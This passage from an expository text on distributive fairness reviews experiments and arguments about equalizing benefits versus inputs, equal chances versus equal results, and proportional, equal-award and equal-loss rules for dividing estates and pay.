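A market would also give Jones all the grapefruits if the men started with equal halves. Jones would swap his six avocados for Smith's six grapefruits, and Smith, who likes both equally, would lose nothing. Yaari and Bar-Hillel cite Dworkin as a defender of this kind of market. Only 2 percent of respondents supported its result when the question concerned needs, compared with 35 percent when it concerned tastes. Dworkin makes roughly the same distinction, leaving tastes to the market and handling disability through insurance.

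An allocation rule based only on the fruit and the size of the benefits can't reproduce this pattern, because both are the same for needs and tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel examined nine such rules from economics and philosophy, and each produced the same allocation in both problems.

Differing beliefs are a stranger case. Whatever the fruit contains, it contains the same for both men, so there is a good argument for the even split, which gives each man 600 mg whether Jones or Smith is right about the fruit. The popular division, with eight grapefruits for Jones, gives Jones 800 mg and Smith 400 mg if Jones is right, and the reverse if Smith is right.

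Comments from respondents suggest that many chose it because each man would think he was getting 800 mg. More than half of a group of 44 economists and economics graduate students also chose it, after having several weeks to consider the problem. The choice has some merit, since each man, by his own estimate, would prefer it to the even split, and insisting on the even split would overrule them both.

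To remove that complication, Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked 62 people how to divide an inheritance of $1,000 between two brothers. One brother is convinced that the estate is worth $1,200 and the other $800. They aren't on speaking terms, so neither will learn what the other gets. Giving the first brother $600 and the second $400 lets each believe that he received half, while giving them $500 each makes the amounts equal. Of the respondents, 52 percent chose equal amounts and 48 percent chose the division that each brother would believe gave him half.

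### Did respondents know enough to choose?

In *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments*, the psychologist Baron (1993) objects that problems like the grapefruit one give people too little information. As a utilitarian, he thinks the best decision is the one that does most, in total, to achieve the goals of everyone affected, so he needs to know how much good each extra milligram does. If every milligram is equally valuable, Jones should get all the grapefruits. If people need 800 mg to stay alive, he should get eight. If extra vitamins do less and less good, at the same rate for both men, the best number is somewhere between eight and 12. So the people who chose 800 mg each may not have been trying to equalize anything.

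Baron is right that the question didn't specify how much extra vitamins help. "The more the better" means only that they do help. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention diminishing benefits in a footnote and ask readers to suppose that the effect is negligible here, but the question itself did not include that assumption.

Even so, the version with 20 mg per fruit makes Baron's alternatives less plausible. Respondents who thought that 800 mg was the minimum for survival would not have chosen 400 mg each, which would kill both men. Benefits would have to diminish very steeply to explain that choice. Starting from 400 mg each, moving two grapefruits from Smith to Jones takes 40 mg from Smith and gives Jones 200 mg. A utilitarian would refuse only if the 40 mg did Smith more good than the 200 mg did Jones, or if envy or some other side effect made up the difference. It is simpler to suppose that most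 respondents wanted the two amounts to be equal.

The objection is stronger against the comparison between needs and tastes. Jones will buy "any number" of grapefruits at up to a dollar a pound, which suggests that each one is worth as much to him as the last. Respondents had no such information about vitamins. Some of them may have applied utilitarian reasoning in both cases, assuming that additional vitamins bring less and less benefit while Jones enjoys every grapefruit equally.

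The layout of the options may also have contributed. Yaari and Bar-Hillel report that the options listed the vitamins each man would receive as well as the fruit, and people tend to equalize the quantity they are shown. The problems about tastes had no vitamin totals to equalize. Repeating the experiment with the same information about diminishing benefits and the same display of totals in every version would help show whether these differences mattered.

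Baron accepts that experiments like this can reveal the rules of thumb people use when information is missing. This helps a specifier, because people who ask for equal shares seldom say how quickly the benefits diminish. But if Smith later turns out to be healthy on 600 mg, the 82 percent might no longer want him to have 800.

### Equal value or no envy

So far, equalizing benefits has meant comparing one person's benefit with another's. This is reasonable when the benefit is milligrams of a vitamin, but harder when it is enjoyment. Another approach is to ask each person only whether they would rather have someone else's share.

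These two approaches correspond to two standard definitions. An allocation is equitable if every recipient gets the same amount of value, each by their own valuation. It is envy-free if no recipient prefers another's share to their own. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) shows how the two differ, using three goods that can't be split.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
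|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first person | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Value to the second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |

If the first person gets good 3 and the second gets good 1, each values their own good at 35, so the allocation is equitable. But the first person values good 1 at 45 and would rather have it. If the first person gets good 1 and the second gets good 2, they value their own goods at 45 and 40. These values are unequal, but neither person wants to swap, since the first values good 2 at only 20 and the second values good 1 at 35. Both are also better off than under the first allocation.

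One good is left over in each case. In the envy-free allocation, giving good 3 to the first person would make the second envious, because the second values goods 1 and 3 together at 60. Giving it to the second person would make the first envious, because the first values goods 2 and 3 together at 55.

The grapefruit problem contains the same conflict. When Smith gets 20 mg per fruit, the popular division gives Jones four grapefruits and Smith eight. Jones gets 400 mg from his own share but would get 800 mg from Smith's. The 82 percent who chose this division accepted that Jones would have good reason to envy Smith.

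Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, tested the two criteria against each other with 267 economics and law students in Bonn. The students saw up to ten tables like the one above, which Hosseini and Khanna later reused to test language models, and wrote down the allocation they thought fairest. They could leave goods unallocated, and in most problems they acted as impartial arbiters. The table below shows four problems in which perfect equality was possible but would make at least one recipient envy another.

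| Problem | Values under perfect equality | Chose it | Values under an envy-free alternative | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four goods, first version | 45, 45, 45 | 26.2% | 47, 48, 43 | 26.2% |
| Four goods, second version | 45, 45, 45 | 32.6% | 48, 60, 52 | 28.1% |
| Four goods, with the student as first recipient | 43, 43, 43 | 30.0% | 60, 54, 49 | 34.1% |
| Six goods | 45, 45, 45 | 9.3% | 52, 48, 51 | 50.0% |

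In the last three problems, the alternative gives everyone more than perfect equality does. About 30 percent of the students still chose equality in two of them. Only the problem with six goods produced a clear preference for the alternative. The highest and lowest values in that problem differ by only four, compared with 11 and 12 in the other two. The perfectly equal allocation may also have been harder to find among six goods.

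Students were also willing to waste goods for the sake of equality. In the simplest problem, two people value one good at 49 and 47, another at 46 and 48, and a third at 5 each. Seventy percent of the students gave each person the good they valued more and threw the third away. The two people end up with 49 and 48, and neither envies the other, so we can't tell from this problem which of the two criteria the students had in mind.

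A problem with money better distinguishes a preference for equal values from a preference for removing envy. More than 80 percent of the students allocated three goods so that the recipients had values of 45, 40 and 45, with five units of money left to give out. The third recipient valued the first recipient's good at 50, and so envied the first. Giving the money to the second recipient would make all three values 45, while giving it to the third would remove the envy. About 66 percent of these students gave it to the second recipient and 15 percent to the third.

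Envy still had some influence when equality couldn't decide between allocations. In one problem, two allocations both gave the recipients 40, 52 and 52, but only one was free of envy. Of the students, 27.8 percent chose the envy-free allocation and 12.5 percent chose the other. This agrees with the earlier bargaining experiments of Herreiner and Puppe (2004), in which envy-freeness mattered as a secondary criterion.

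In their written explanations, most students described a procedure, usually giving each person the good he or she valued most, and many of the rest appealed to equality. Law students chose perfect equality less often than economics students in some problems, so the percentages would probably change with a different mix of people.

The tables gave the students numbers for how much each person valued a good, but no reasons for the differences. Many students equalized the numbers. The grapefruit results suggest that fewer would have done so if they had known that the numbers described tastes.

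### Parents who divide tutoring

The grapefruit and the goods in Bonn were hypothetical, but *Not Playing Favorites* (Berry, Dizon-Ross and Jagnani, 2020) studied real decisions by parents in rural Malawi, each with two children in grades 5 to 7. The children would take a test and earn money according to their scores. Before the test, each parent divided ten lottery tickets between the two children. The researchers drew one ticket, and the child who held it got an hour of tutoring.

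A parent could aim for three things here, and Berry and colleagues wrote them into one formula:

U = λ(E₁ + E₂) − α|E₁ − E₂| − β|x₁ − x₂|

Here E₁ and E₂ are the children's expected earnings and x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, meaning the tickets each child gets. The weight λ measures how much the parent cares about total earnings, α how much the parent dislikes a gap in earnings, and β how much the parent dislikes a gap in inputs. (The full version also allows for a favourite child.)

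A parent who cares only about total earnings should give all ten tickets to whichever child would gain more from tutoring. Suppose tutoring would raise one child's payment by 1,000 kwacha and the other's by 100. Giving the first child all ten tickets adds 1,000 kwacha to the family's expected earnings, while giving each child five adds 550.

Parents nevertheless chose exactly equal inputs about 35 percent of the time and gave all the tickets to one child 45 percent of the time. When one child earned ten times as much per point as the other, at least 30 percent of parents still split the tickets evenly. The average parent earned roughly 40 percent less than the maximum. Berry and colleagues estimate that parents would give up about 1,300 kwacha, or 90 percent of an adult's daily wage, to give their children equal inputs.

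Misunderstanding the lottery doesn't explain these choices. In a check that Berry and colleagues (2019) describe in an earlier draft, parents divided tickets between two cash prizes instead of two children, and in 97 percent of the allocations they put all the tickets on one prize. Fear of the children's reaction is also an unlikely explanation, because the children didn't know that their parents had any say in the tutoring.

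Berry and colleagues sometimes gave one child a lump sum to test whether parents cared about equal earnings. This widened the gap in earnings without changing what either child would gain from tutoring, so a parent who wanted equal earnings should have moved tickets to the other child. The researchers found no sign that parents did so.

The result doesn't hold everywhere. In the published version, Berry, Dizon-Ross and Jagnani (2025) add parents in higher-income countries, who also favoured equal inputs but cared about equal earnings too. Those parents answered a hypothetical online survey (Berry et al., 2024, draft), so the difference could be due to the lack of real money as much as to the country. Across the two experiments, parents were willing to give up 15 to 45 percent of their earnings for equal inputs.

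Another experiment, with poor parents in India, also found little concern for equal outcomes. According to *Parental Investments and Intra household Inequality in Child Human Capital*, these parents cared mainly about efficiency and invested more in higher-achieving children because they thought those children would gain more from schooling. This is compatible with the results from Malawi, where parents also sent more tickets to a child whose returns had increased, but it shows that equal inputs are only one of the things parents want.

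### Why the recipients differ

The parents in Malawi equalized what they gave, whereas most people in the grapefruit problem equalized what Jones and Smith got out of the fruit. One possible reason is that a child's payment depended on a test. Berry and colleagues suggest that parents may have seen the payments as earned income, and many people think unequal earnings are fair. Jones and Smith, by contrast, did nothing to earn their different metabolisms. But the parents may also have equalized the tickets because the tickets were what they controlled, as the planners did with tokens in Exley and Kessler's experiments.

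Together, the experiments suggest that the currency people have in mind depends on why the recipients differ. Bar-Hillel (1992) reports a similar pattern in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, from a wider set of problems, some with only one kind of fruit. People give more to whoever gets less out of each unit when needs differ, but to whoever gets more out of it when enjoyment differs. Only a minority wanted shares to follow beliefs, which had more support in the problem with two fruits. The even split may have been less attractive in the two-fruit problem because it gave Jones avocados he thought were worthless.

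A specifier therefore needs to know the cause of a difference as well as its size, and the cause can be hard to observe. Suppose Jones and Smith each value a milligram of vitamin F at one cent. If Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 mg and an avocado none, he will pay up to a dollar for a grapefruit and nothing for an avocado. If Smith believes that both contain 50 mg, he will pay up to 50 cents for either. A shopkeeper, or a designer who inferred people's preferences from what they buy, would see the same purchases as in the problem about tastes.

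Some cases are hard to classify even with all the facts. Yaari and Bar-Hillel borrow Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials. An arts fund that regards the materials as a need would give him more than it gives a painter. A fund that regards them as a taste might give both artists the same amount, and one that cares about productivity would first assess his sculptures.

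## Equal chances or equal results

Suppose two people have to share $100 and toss a coin for all of it. Before the toss, each has an equal chance of winning and an expected amount of $50. After it, one has $100 and the other has nothing. The division is equal ex ante, meaning before chance settles the outcome, but as unequal as possible ex post, meaning afterwards.

Giving each person $50 would have been equal by both standards. If two people get the same amount however chance turns out, their expected amounts are also the same. The coin toss shows that equal expected amounts don't guarantee equal results. The two standards lead to different judgments mostly when equal results are impossible, often because nobody can split the thing in question, or when they would require too great a sacrifice.

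### Twenty lottery tickets

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) begins with a lottery for a cash prize. There are 20 tickets, ten red and ten blue, and two equally deserving households. Household A already holds all the red tickets and did nothing to earn them. Someone asked to allocate the blue tickets will usually give all ten to household B, so that each household has ten.

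The giver then learns that the winning ticket is blue, but not which blue ticket it is, and may reallocate the tickets. A's red tickets are now worthless, and B is certain to win if nothing changes. Most people now give each household five blue tickets.

Each decision looks fair, but together they favour A. The winning ticket has a 50 percent chance of being red, in which case A wins, and a 50 percent chance of being blue, in which case A wins half the time. A's overall chance is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent. More generally, if A starts with r of the ten red tickets and the giver splits the blue ones evenly after a blue draw, A's overall chance is (r + 5)/20, which is one half only if r = 5.

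The economist Mark Machina told a similar story about a mother with one treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She would rather flip a coin than hand the treat to either child. Abby wins the flip, and Ben points out that by his mother's own standard she should flip again. She refuses because he has had his chance. If she gave Ben a second flip whenever he lost the first, his chance of getting the treat would be 75 percent. The giver who splits the blue tickets evenly in effect gives household A that second flip.

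To see how common this is, Andreoni and colleagues ran a series of experiments with 702 people at the University of California, San Diego. The households were real families in Kenya, and the prize was a $10 donation through GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money directly to poor households. A computer divided ten tickets between the two families, for example seven and three or ten and none, and the subject divided the other ten. Subjects saw photographs of possible recipients but didn't know which family was A and which was B, so they had no reason to favour either.

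In one group, subjects made their decisions before the draw and then unexpectedly got to revise them after learning that one of their own tickets had won. They revised 68 percent of these decisions, and 79 percent of subjects revised at least one. Most revisions were to five tickets each. Across the four main groups, subjects most often balanced all 20 tickets first and then split their own ten evenly, which happened in 44 percent of cases. In another 17 percent, they balanced all 20 and left them that way. Some groups had already made decisions after a draw earlier in the session, but this had no detectable effect on their revisions.

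When asked why, nearly all the subjects who switched said they had wanted equal chances both times. One described the revision as "Same thing as the first time", and nobody mentioned a conflict between the two choices.

These subjects never chose equal results, since one family would get the whole $10 whatever they did. They only changed the moment from which they counted chances. Andreoni and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where subjects could split the prize itself. For example, a coin toss decides between a fixed division, which gives A all $10, and a division the subject chooses. If the subject gives B all $10, A and B have equal expected amounts before the toss. If the coin selects the subject's division and the subject then changes it to $5 each, the results are equal in that case, but A's expected amount before the toss rises to $7.50 and B's falls to $2.50.

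### A change of mind or a steady rule

Andreoni and colleagues consider two explanations for the switch. In the first, the giver cares about each household's expected welfare, which depends on its chance p of winning:

expected welfare = p × (welfare if it wins) + (1 − p) × (welfare if it loses)

If the households are alike and the giver prefers equal expectations to unequal ones, it is best to give each household a one-half chance of winning. When the giver learns the winning colour, the chances change, and the giver revises the division of the tickets to restore them to one half. But the original division already determined who would win for every possible ticket, so revising it undoes a plan that had made the overall chances equal. Economists call this kind of reversal time inconsistency.

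In the second explanation, the giver follows a rule about actions rather than judging them by the overall chances they produce. In an earlier draft of *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) describe the rule as equalizing the chances of winning at the moment of acting. Someone who follows it gives B all the blue tickets before the draw and splits them after it, without having changed her mind.

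The explanations predict different preferences before the draw. A time-inconsistent giver who knows her own habits should want to rule out revising the division later, while a rule-follower should want to stay free to revise it. If they have to state in advance what should happen after a blue draw, the time-inconsistent giver should repeat her original division and the rule-follower should ask for an even split.

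In the test of advance plans, 46 subjects divided their tickets and later, still knowing nothing about the draw, wrote instructions in case one of those tickets won. Of the instructions, 57 percent called for an even split and only 16 percent kept the households' total tickets equal. The figures had been almost the same for people who revised after the draw, at 53 and 15 percent. Many subjects therefore planned in advance for unequal overall chances.

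The results of the other test are less clear. After four rounds in which they could revise their decisions, 72 subjects could choose whether to give up that option in four more. They gave it up 41 percent of the time, kept it 30 percent of the time, and otherwise said they didn't care. Revisions fell from 65 to 37 percent of decisions. Taken alone, this suggests that many people saw their revisions as a weakness.

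But most of the people who gave up the option to revise had not been switching. Subjects who had moved from balancing all 20 tickets to splitting their own ten at both opportunities chose to keep the option more than half the time and gave it up only 17 percent of the time. Those who had never revised gave it up more than 65 percent of the time, perhaps to avoid entering the same answer twice. When subjects deliberately kept the option, they revised 85 percent of their decisions.

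Both tests suggest that most people who switch are following the steady rule, though a minority seems to want protection from its own later choices. It's less clear whether the rule-followers know that their rule gives one household a 75 percent chance and don't mind, or have never worked that out. Andreoni and colleagues leave this open. Showing people the overall chances before they confirm a plan would help settle it.

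### The value of an equal chance

Baron, the utilitarian who objected to the grapefruit problem, doubts that equal chances are worth pursuing at all. Suppose an uncle can give each of his two nephews one lottery ticket, or give one nephew ten tickets and the other none. Many people would choose one each, even if the nephews would never find out. Baron replies that the usual reason for spreading money around doesn't apply to chances of winning it. A second $1,000 usually does a person less good than the first, but a second ticket adds as much to the chance of winning as the first. Giving ten tickets to one nephew therefore does more expected good than giving one to each.

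His argument also applies to the Kenyan families. If the two possible outcomes, A wins and B wins, are equally good, then every division of the tickets is equally good on average. Someone who reasoned this way would have no preference among the divisions and would accept a lopsided one for the sake of any small improvement.

Andreoni and colleagues offered 72 subjects such an exchange. After dividing their ten tickets, the subjects could raise the prize by giving all ten to the household they had treated less generously. They refused 75 percent of the time when this would have added ten cents to the $10 prize, and 47 percent when it would have added $5. Baron could call these refusals a mistake that would leave poor families with less money. The refusals still show that many people value equal chances for their own sake, so a specifier can't assume that people want them only as a substitute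 for equal results.

People also care about both chances and results when lives are at stake. Keller and Sarin (1988), in *Equity in Social Risk*, asked people to judge policies that distribute risks of death differently. Baron describes hypothetical options of this kind, each with two people at risk and one expected death.

| What happens | Risk to each person | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The first person dies and the second lives | 100% and 0% | unequal |
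| A coin toss decides which of them dies | 50% and 50% | unequal |
| A coin toss decides whether both die or both live | 50% and 50% | equal |

Subjects preferred tossing a coin to decide who dies over the certain death of the first person, and they preferred the shared fate to both. The first preference favours equal chances and the second favours equal results. Baron suggests emotional reasons for these preferences, since a coin toss leaves both people some hope until it lands and a shared fate leaves no survivor to grieve. *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Feldman and López Vargas, 2023) also found both concerns in an experiment with smaller stakes. Most subjects sought ex ante fairness and also adjusted the risks they took because they cared about unequal outcomes.

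The preference for a shared fate may not extend to larger groups. Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that wanting to equalize individual risks conflicts with wanting to avoid catastrophes. If one person is certain to die and another is safe, exactly one person dies. If each instead faces an independent 50 percent risk, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 25 percent chance that both die and a 25 percent chance that neither does.

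A survey reported in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* compared the certain loss of one unidentified life among N people with an independent 1/N risk of death for each of them. With ten people, each person's risk is 10 percent either way, provided everyone is equally likely to be the single victim. But the independent risks give a 35 percent chance of no deaths, a 39 percent chance of one, and a 26 percent chance of two or more. Most respondents were averse to catastrophe, which favours the certain loss of one life. That aversion conflicts with the preference for the shared fate in the table, where both people might die. So people who agree that everyone should bear the same risk may still disagree about whether everyone's fates should be linked.

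Equal risks may also seem unfair if some people gain more than others from whatever creates the risk. Keller and Sarin found that the distribution of benefits affects which risks people judge fair. For example, residents near a chemical plant might accept a higher risk than the rest of the town in return for lower taxes.

### Luck, choice and equal opportunity

None of the Kenyan families chose to enter a lottery. When people do choose a risk, it may seem fair for them to keep their winnings and bear their losses. Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Just Luck*, an experiment on risk-taking and redistribution.

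Suppose three people can each take $40 or toss a coin for $100 or nothing. One takes the $40. The other two toss, and one of them wins. There are at least three ways to respond.

- Someone who looks only at opportunities leaves everyone with what they have, because all three had the same options.
- Someone who looks only at results pools the $140 and gives each person about $46.67.
- Someone who wants to correct for luck but not for choice splits the $100 between the two who tossed, so each has $50, and leaves the cautious person with $40.

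Cappelen and colleagues found support for more than one of these approaches. Many participants cared only about the opportunities people had beforehand, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Many also treated inequalities due to luck differently from those due to choice. These patterns held for people with their own money at stake and for impartial spectators. For most people, therefore, choosing to gamble doesn't rule out redistribution afterwards, at least if everyone who took the gamble faced the same odds.

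The coin-toss example also shows why "equal opportunity" is hard to turn into a rule. All three people had the same options, but the one who took $40 had no chance of getting $100, so equal opportunities did not give them equal odds. If people must pay to take part, their starting resources matter too. The table shows three versions of a raffle between two people for a single prize, with tickets at $10 each.

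| What is equal | What happens | Tickets | Chances of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules | Anyone may buy tickets; one person has $10, the other $90, and both spend everything | 1 and 9 | 10% and 90% |
| Starting resources | Each has $50; one spends it all, the other buys one ticket and keeps $40 | 5 and 1 | 83% and 17% |
| The odds | The organizer gives each person five tickets | 5 and 5 | 50% and 50% |

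An organizer could describe any of these raffles as giving both people an equal opportunity. Someone who accepts inequalities that result from choice could approve of the second raffle, where the odds differ because of what each person decided to buy, and reject the first, where they differ because of how much money each person had. Someone who wants equal odds would reject both. Applying the same rules to everyone requires the least information, because the organizer needn't know what anyone owns, but in this example it also allows the largest gap in odds.

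### Writing chance into a rule

Anyone who wants to equalize chances must first say when to assess them. Andreoni and colleagues use health insurance as an example. If everyone can buy fairly priced insurance while healthy, their opportunities are equal at that point. Some people decline, fall ill, and can then get coverage only at very high prices. The public may then want to forbid insurers from charging more for existing illnesses. But people who expect such a rule have less reason to buy insurance while healthy, which can leave insurers with mostly sick customers. A survey about fair insurance could therefore produce different rules depending on whether it describes people before or after they fall ill.

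The rule must also specify which losses people share. A farming cooperative might compensate members for hail but not for a bad bet on crop prices. Many participants in *Just Luck* would recognize the distinction, but it can be hard to apply. A farmer who planted in a valley known for hail chose part of that risk, and the cooperative has to decide how much of the loss to attribute to luck.

Finally, the specifier must decide whether a fair lottery counts as an equal share of something people can't divide. Suppose two sisters inherit a piano worth $1,000 and want to share it equally. If equal chances are enough, they can toss a coin, and the loser gets nothing. If they want equal results, the sister who keeps the piano can pay the other $500, or they can sell it and split the money. They could also take turns with the piano, which wouldn't be possible with a kidney. If they choose the coin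 toss, they should agree beforehand that the loser can't ask for a second one.

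## Equal awards, equal losses or equal final holdings

Two people have claims of 100 and 300 on an estate that contains only 200. They agree to share it equally, but three different divisions could truthfully be called equal. The person with the smaller claim proposes 100 each. The other objects that this would pay the smaller claim in full and leave her 200 short, so she proposes that they share the loss equally. The claims exceed the estate by 200, so each person would lose 100, which gives the smaller claimant nothing and the larger claimant 200. A mediator suggests paying both the same fraction of their claims, which gives them 50 and 150.

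Economists call this a claims problem. E is the amount available, cᵢ is person i's claim, and C is the sum of all claims, which is larger than E. The three proposals correspond to three standard rules.

| Rule | Award to person i | Awards here | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | min(cᵢ, λ) | 100 and 100 | the amount received |
| Constrained equal losses | max(0, cᵢ − λ) | 0 and 200 | the amount lost |
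| Proportional | cᵢ × E/C | 50 and 150 | the fraction of the claim paid |

λ is whatever value makes the awards add up to E, and here it is 100 under both constrained rules. The constraints stop anyone from receiving more than their claim or less than nothing. With an estate of 240, equal awards would be 120 each, so the smaller claimant would get only the 100 claimed and the other would get 140. With an estate of 160, equal losses would be 120 each. The smaller claimant would have to pay in 20, so the rule sets that award to zero and gives the other claimant all 160.

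The equal awards rule equalizes how much each person receives, measured from zero, while the equal losses rule equalizes how far each person's award falls short of their claim. The proportional rule also measures from zero, but it equalizes awards as fractions of claims instead of as amounts of money. Gächter and Riedl (2006) likewise observe in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims* that all three rules rest on equality but apply it to different variables.

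None of these rules depends on what else the claimants own. If the person with the smaller claim has 40 in savings and the other has nothing, equal final holdings of 120 each would require awards of 80 and 120 respectively.

### The same sum or the same percentage

Pay rises and pay cuts involve the same choice. In an example from Moulin, a pianist who used to earn $50,000 a year and a violinist who used to earn $100,000 form a duo. The table shows how they might divide $210,000 in a good year, which is $60,000 more than their old salaries combined, and $90,000 in a bad year, which is $60,000 less.

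| What is equal | Good year: pianist and violinist | Bad year: pianist and violinist |
|---|---|---|
| The sum added or taken away | $80,000 and $130,000 | $20,000 and $70,000 |
| The percentage added or taken away | $70,000 and $140,000 | $30,000 and $60,000 |
| Final pay | $105,000 and $105,000 | $45,000 and $45,000 |

If the choice is between equal sums and equal percentages, the pianist does better with equal sums in a good year and equal percentages in a bad one. The opposite is true for the violinist.

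Switching between the two methods can widen the pay gap even if total pay ends up where it began. Suppose the duo's total pay rises from $150,000 to $210,000 and both get the same percentage raise, then it falls back to $150,000 and both take the same cut in dollars. The pianist goes from $50,000 to $70,000 to $40,000, and the violinist from $100,000 to $140,000 to $110,000. The gap has grown from $50,000 to $70,000, although they shared each change equally by one of the two methods.

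Adding the same sum to every income leaves inequality unchanged if inequality means the gap in dollars. In the good year, equal raises of $30,000 keep that gap at $50,000 but reduce the ratio of the two incomes from 2 to about 1.6. Equal percentage raises keep the ratio at 2 but widen the gap to $70,000. Bosmans and Schokkaert (2009), in *Equality preference in the claims problem*, note that the literature on measuring inequality treats distributions as equally unequal when they are proportional to each other. By that convention, equal percentage raises leave inequality unchanged and flat raises reduce it. But the pianist could reply that they both pay the same prices, and that after percentage raises the violinist can buy $70,000 more than she can, instead of $50,000 more.

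### Which split people choose

Bosmans and Schokkaert asked 548 economics and business students in Belgium and Germany to pick the most just division in nine claims problems. Half of the students read about three owners of a firm who had agreed on different salaries because they contributed to different degrees, but couldn't pay themselves in full after a bad month. The other half read about three pensioners with different contribution records whose pensions the government could no longer afford. The amounts were the same in both stories.

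The table shows the results for monthly claims of €1,500, €2,000 and €2,500. The remaining students chose splits that match none of the three rules.

| Available | Rule | Awards | Firm | Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4,500 | equal awards | 1,500, 1,500, 1,500 | 4% | 3% |
| €4,500 | proportional | 1,125, 1,500, 1,875 | 49% | 43% |
| €4,500 | equal losses | 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 | 31% | 29% |
| €3,000 | equal awards | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 4% | 5% |
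| €3,000 | proportional | 750, 1,000, 1,250 | 57% | 52% |
| €3,000 | equal losses | 500, 1,000, 1,500 | 22% | 15% |
| €1,500 | equal awards | 500, 500, 500 | 7% | 14% |
| €1,500 | proportional | 375, 500, 625 | 54% | 43% |
| €1,500 | equal losses | 0, 500, 1,000 | 5% | 3% |

The proportional split was the most popular in all nine problems under both stories. Taking the same sum from everyone had substantial support when the sum was €500, but hardly any when it was €1,500, which would have left one person with nothing. Few students wanted to ignore the differences between the claims altogether.

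The story mattered most when the claims were very unequal. When €3,000 was available to meet claims of €500, €2,000 and €3,500, 40 percent of those who read about pensions chose a split more equal than the proportional one, compared with 15 percent of those who read about the firm. Bosmans and Schokkaert think these students cared more about protecting a minimum income than about making pensions equal. Responses to the two stories differed most where awards fell below about €500 a month, close to the guaranteed minimum income in both countries, and several students mentioned a minimum in their comments. But the stories differed in other ways too. The owners had other income and were short for only a month, while the pensioners faced a lasting cut. The study can't show which of these differences affected the students' choices.

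It also shows that a single answer is weak evidence of the rule someone would want in general. Only 36 percent of the students in the firm group and 19 percent in the pensions group chose the proportional split all nine times. One or two percent always chose equal losses, and nobody always chose equal awards. Some of the support for proportionality may be due to easy arithmetic. With €4,500 for the owners of the firm, 65 percent chose the proportional split when the claims were €1,000, €2,000 and €3,000, compared with 48 or 49 percent for the two less convenient sets of claims.

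Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, varied the story more widely. They gave 164 students at two Spanish universities one problem, in which people with claims of 49, 46 and 5 must divide 20, and told it in six ways. Equal awards would give the claimants 7.5, 7.5 and 5, proportional awards 9.8, 9.2 and 1, and equal losses 11.5, 8.5 and 0.

| Who has the claims | Equal awards | Proportional | Equal losses |
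|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors of a bankrupt bank | 6% | 89% | 5% |
| Shareholders of the bank | 6% | 68% | 26% |
| Charities the bank had promised to support | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| Creditors of someone who died | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Sons whose father promised them money | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| Taxpayers with different incomes | 11% | 56% | 33% |

The proportional rule was the most popular in every case, but its support ranged from 46 to 89 percent, and the second most popular rule varied. In the bank's case, charities with greater social relevance had been promised more, and many students favored those with the larger promises. In the sons' case, many preferred equal awards. Herrero and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Spanish tradition, in which children inherit equal shares of a significant part of an estate.

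In the tax story, the 20 is a burden and the "claims" are incomes, which changes what each rule means. "Equal awards" means that each person pays as nearly as possible the same tax, so the poorest taxpayer pays their entire income of 5. The proportional rule is a flat tax of 20 percent. "Equal losses" takes 11.5, 8.5 and nothing, which leaves incomes of 37.5, 37.5 and 5, as close to equal final holdings as a tax of 20 can get. A third of the students chose this rule.

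### When the money is their own

People answering questionnaires judge other people's claims, whereas claimants in laboratory experiments can gain or lose money. *Fairness in bankruptcy situations* (2015) describes the experimental evidence as more mixed than the questionnaire evidence.

Gächter and Riedl compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They asked 59 students in Vienna how a neutral arbitrator should divide 2,050 between two partners who had previously shared 2,490 according to performance. In one version, the partners' claims were 1,640 and 850, and the students gave the better performer 65.2 percent on average, close to the proportional share of 65.9 percent. In the other version, the claims were 1,980 and 510, and the average was 75.4 percent, below the proportional share of 79.5 percent and very close to the 75.1 percent under constrained equal awards. The proportional rule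 came closest to the individual answers of 32 of the 59 students.

Other students negotiated over real money in 40 pairs. In each pair, the student who did better in a general knowledge quiz earned the larger claim, but the budget then shrank to 2,050, and the pair had 15 minutes to agree on a division or get nothing. In the 31 agreements they reached, the better performer got an average of 57.3 percent when the claims were less unequal and 58.5 percent when they were more unequal. Both averages are much closer to an even split than the arbitrators' answers were.

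The claims still had some influence, since pairs without claims always split the money evenly when they reached an agreement. But neither partner could enforce a claim, and both would get nothing if the talks failed. Gächter and Riedl suggest that this made the even split an obvious settlement. A specifier who copied these agreements would therefore copy the effects of bargaining power as well as views about fairness.

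Herrero and colleagues ran a different kind of experiment with 300 students. In one of their games, each member of a group of three had one of the claims from the table above (49, 46 or 5) and voted for a rule. Members received the award under their chosen rule only if it won the most votes, and otherwise paid a small fine. Some early votes appeared self-interested. In groups that had heard no story about the claims, the largest claimants cast 26 percent of their early votes for equal losses, and the smallest cast 35 percent of theirs for equal awards. In the last ten of twenty rounds, all three members agreed on the proportional rule 66 percent of the time in these groups, and 89 percent in groups that had heard a story.

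That isn't clear evidence that they thought it the fairest rule. With these claims, the proportional split is the best of the three for the middle claimant and second best for the other two, so it is a natural compromise even among selfish players. But groups with a story agreed more, which suggests that ideas about fairness helped.

The procedure alone could also determine the outcome. In three other games, the rules let one claimant force his or her preferred outcome, and at least 96 percent of rounds ended that way.

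### When prior holdings should count

Whoever specifies the principle may also have to decide whether existing claims or holdings should affect the division at all, as the city did when it chose whether to consider household incomes when dividing its $1,200.

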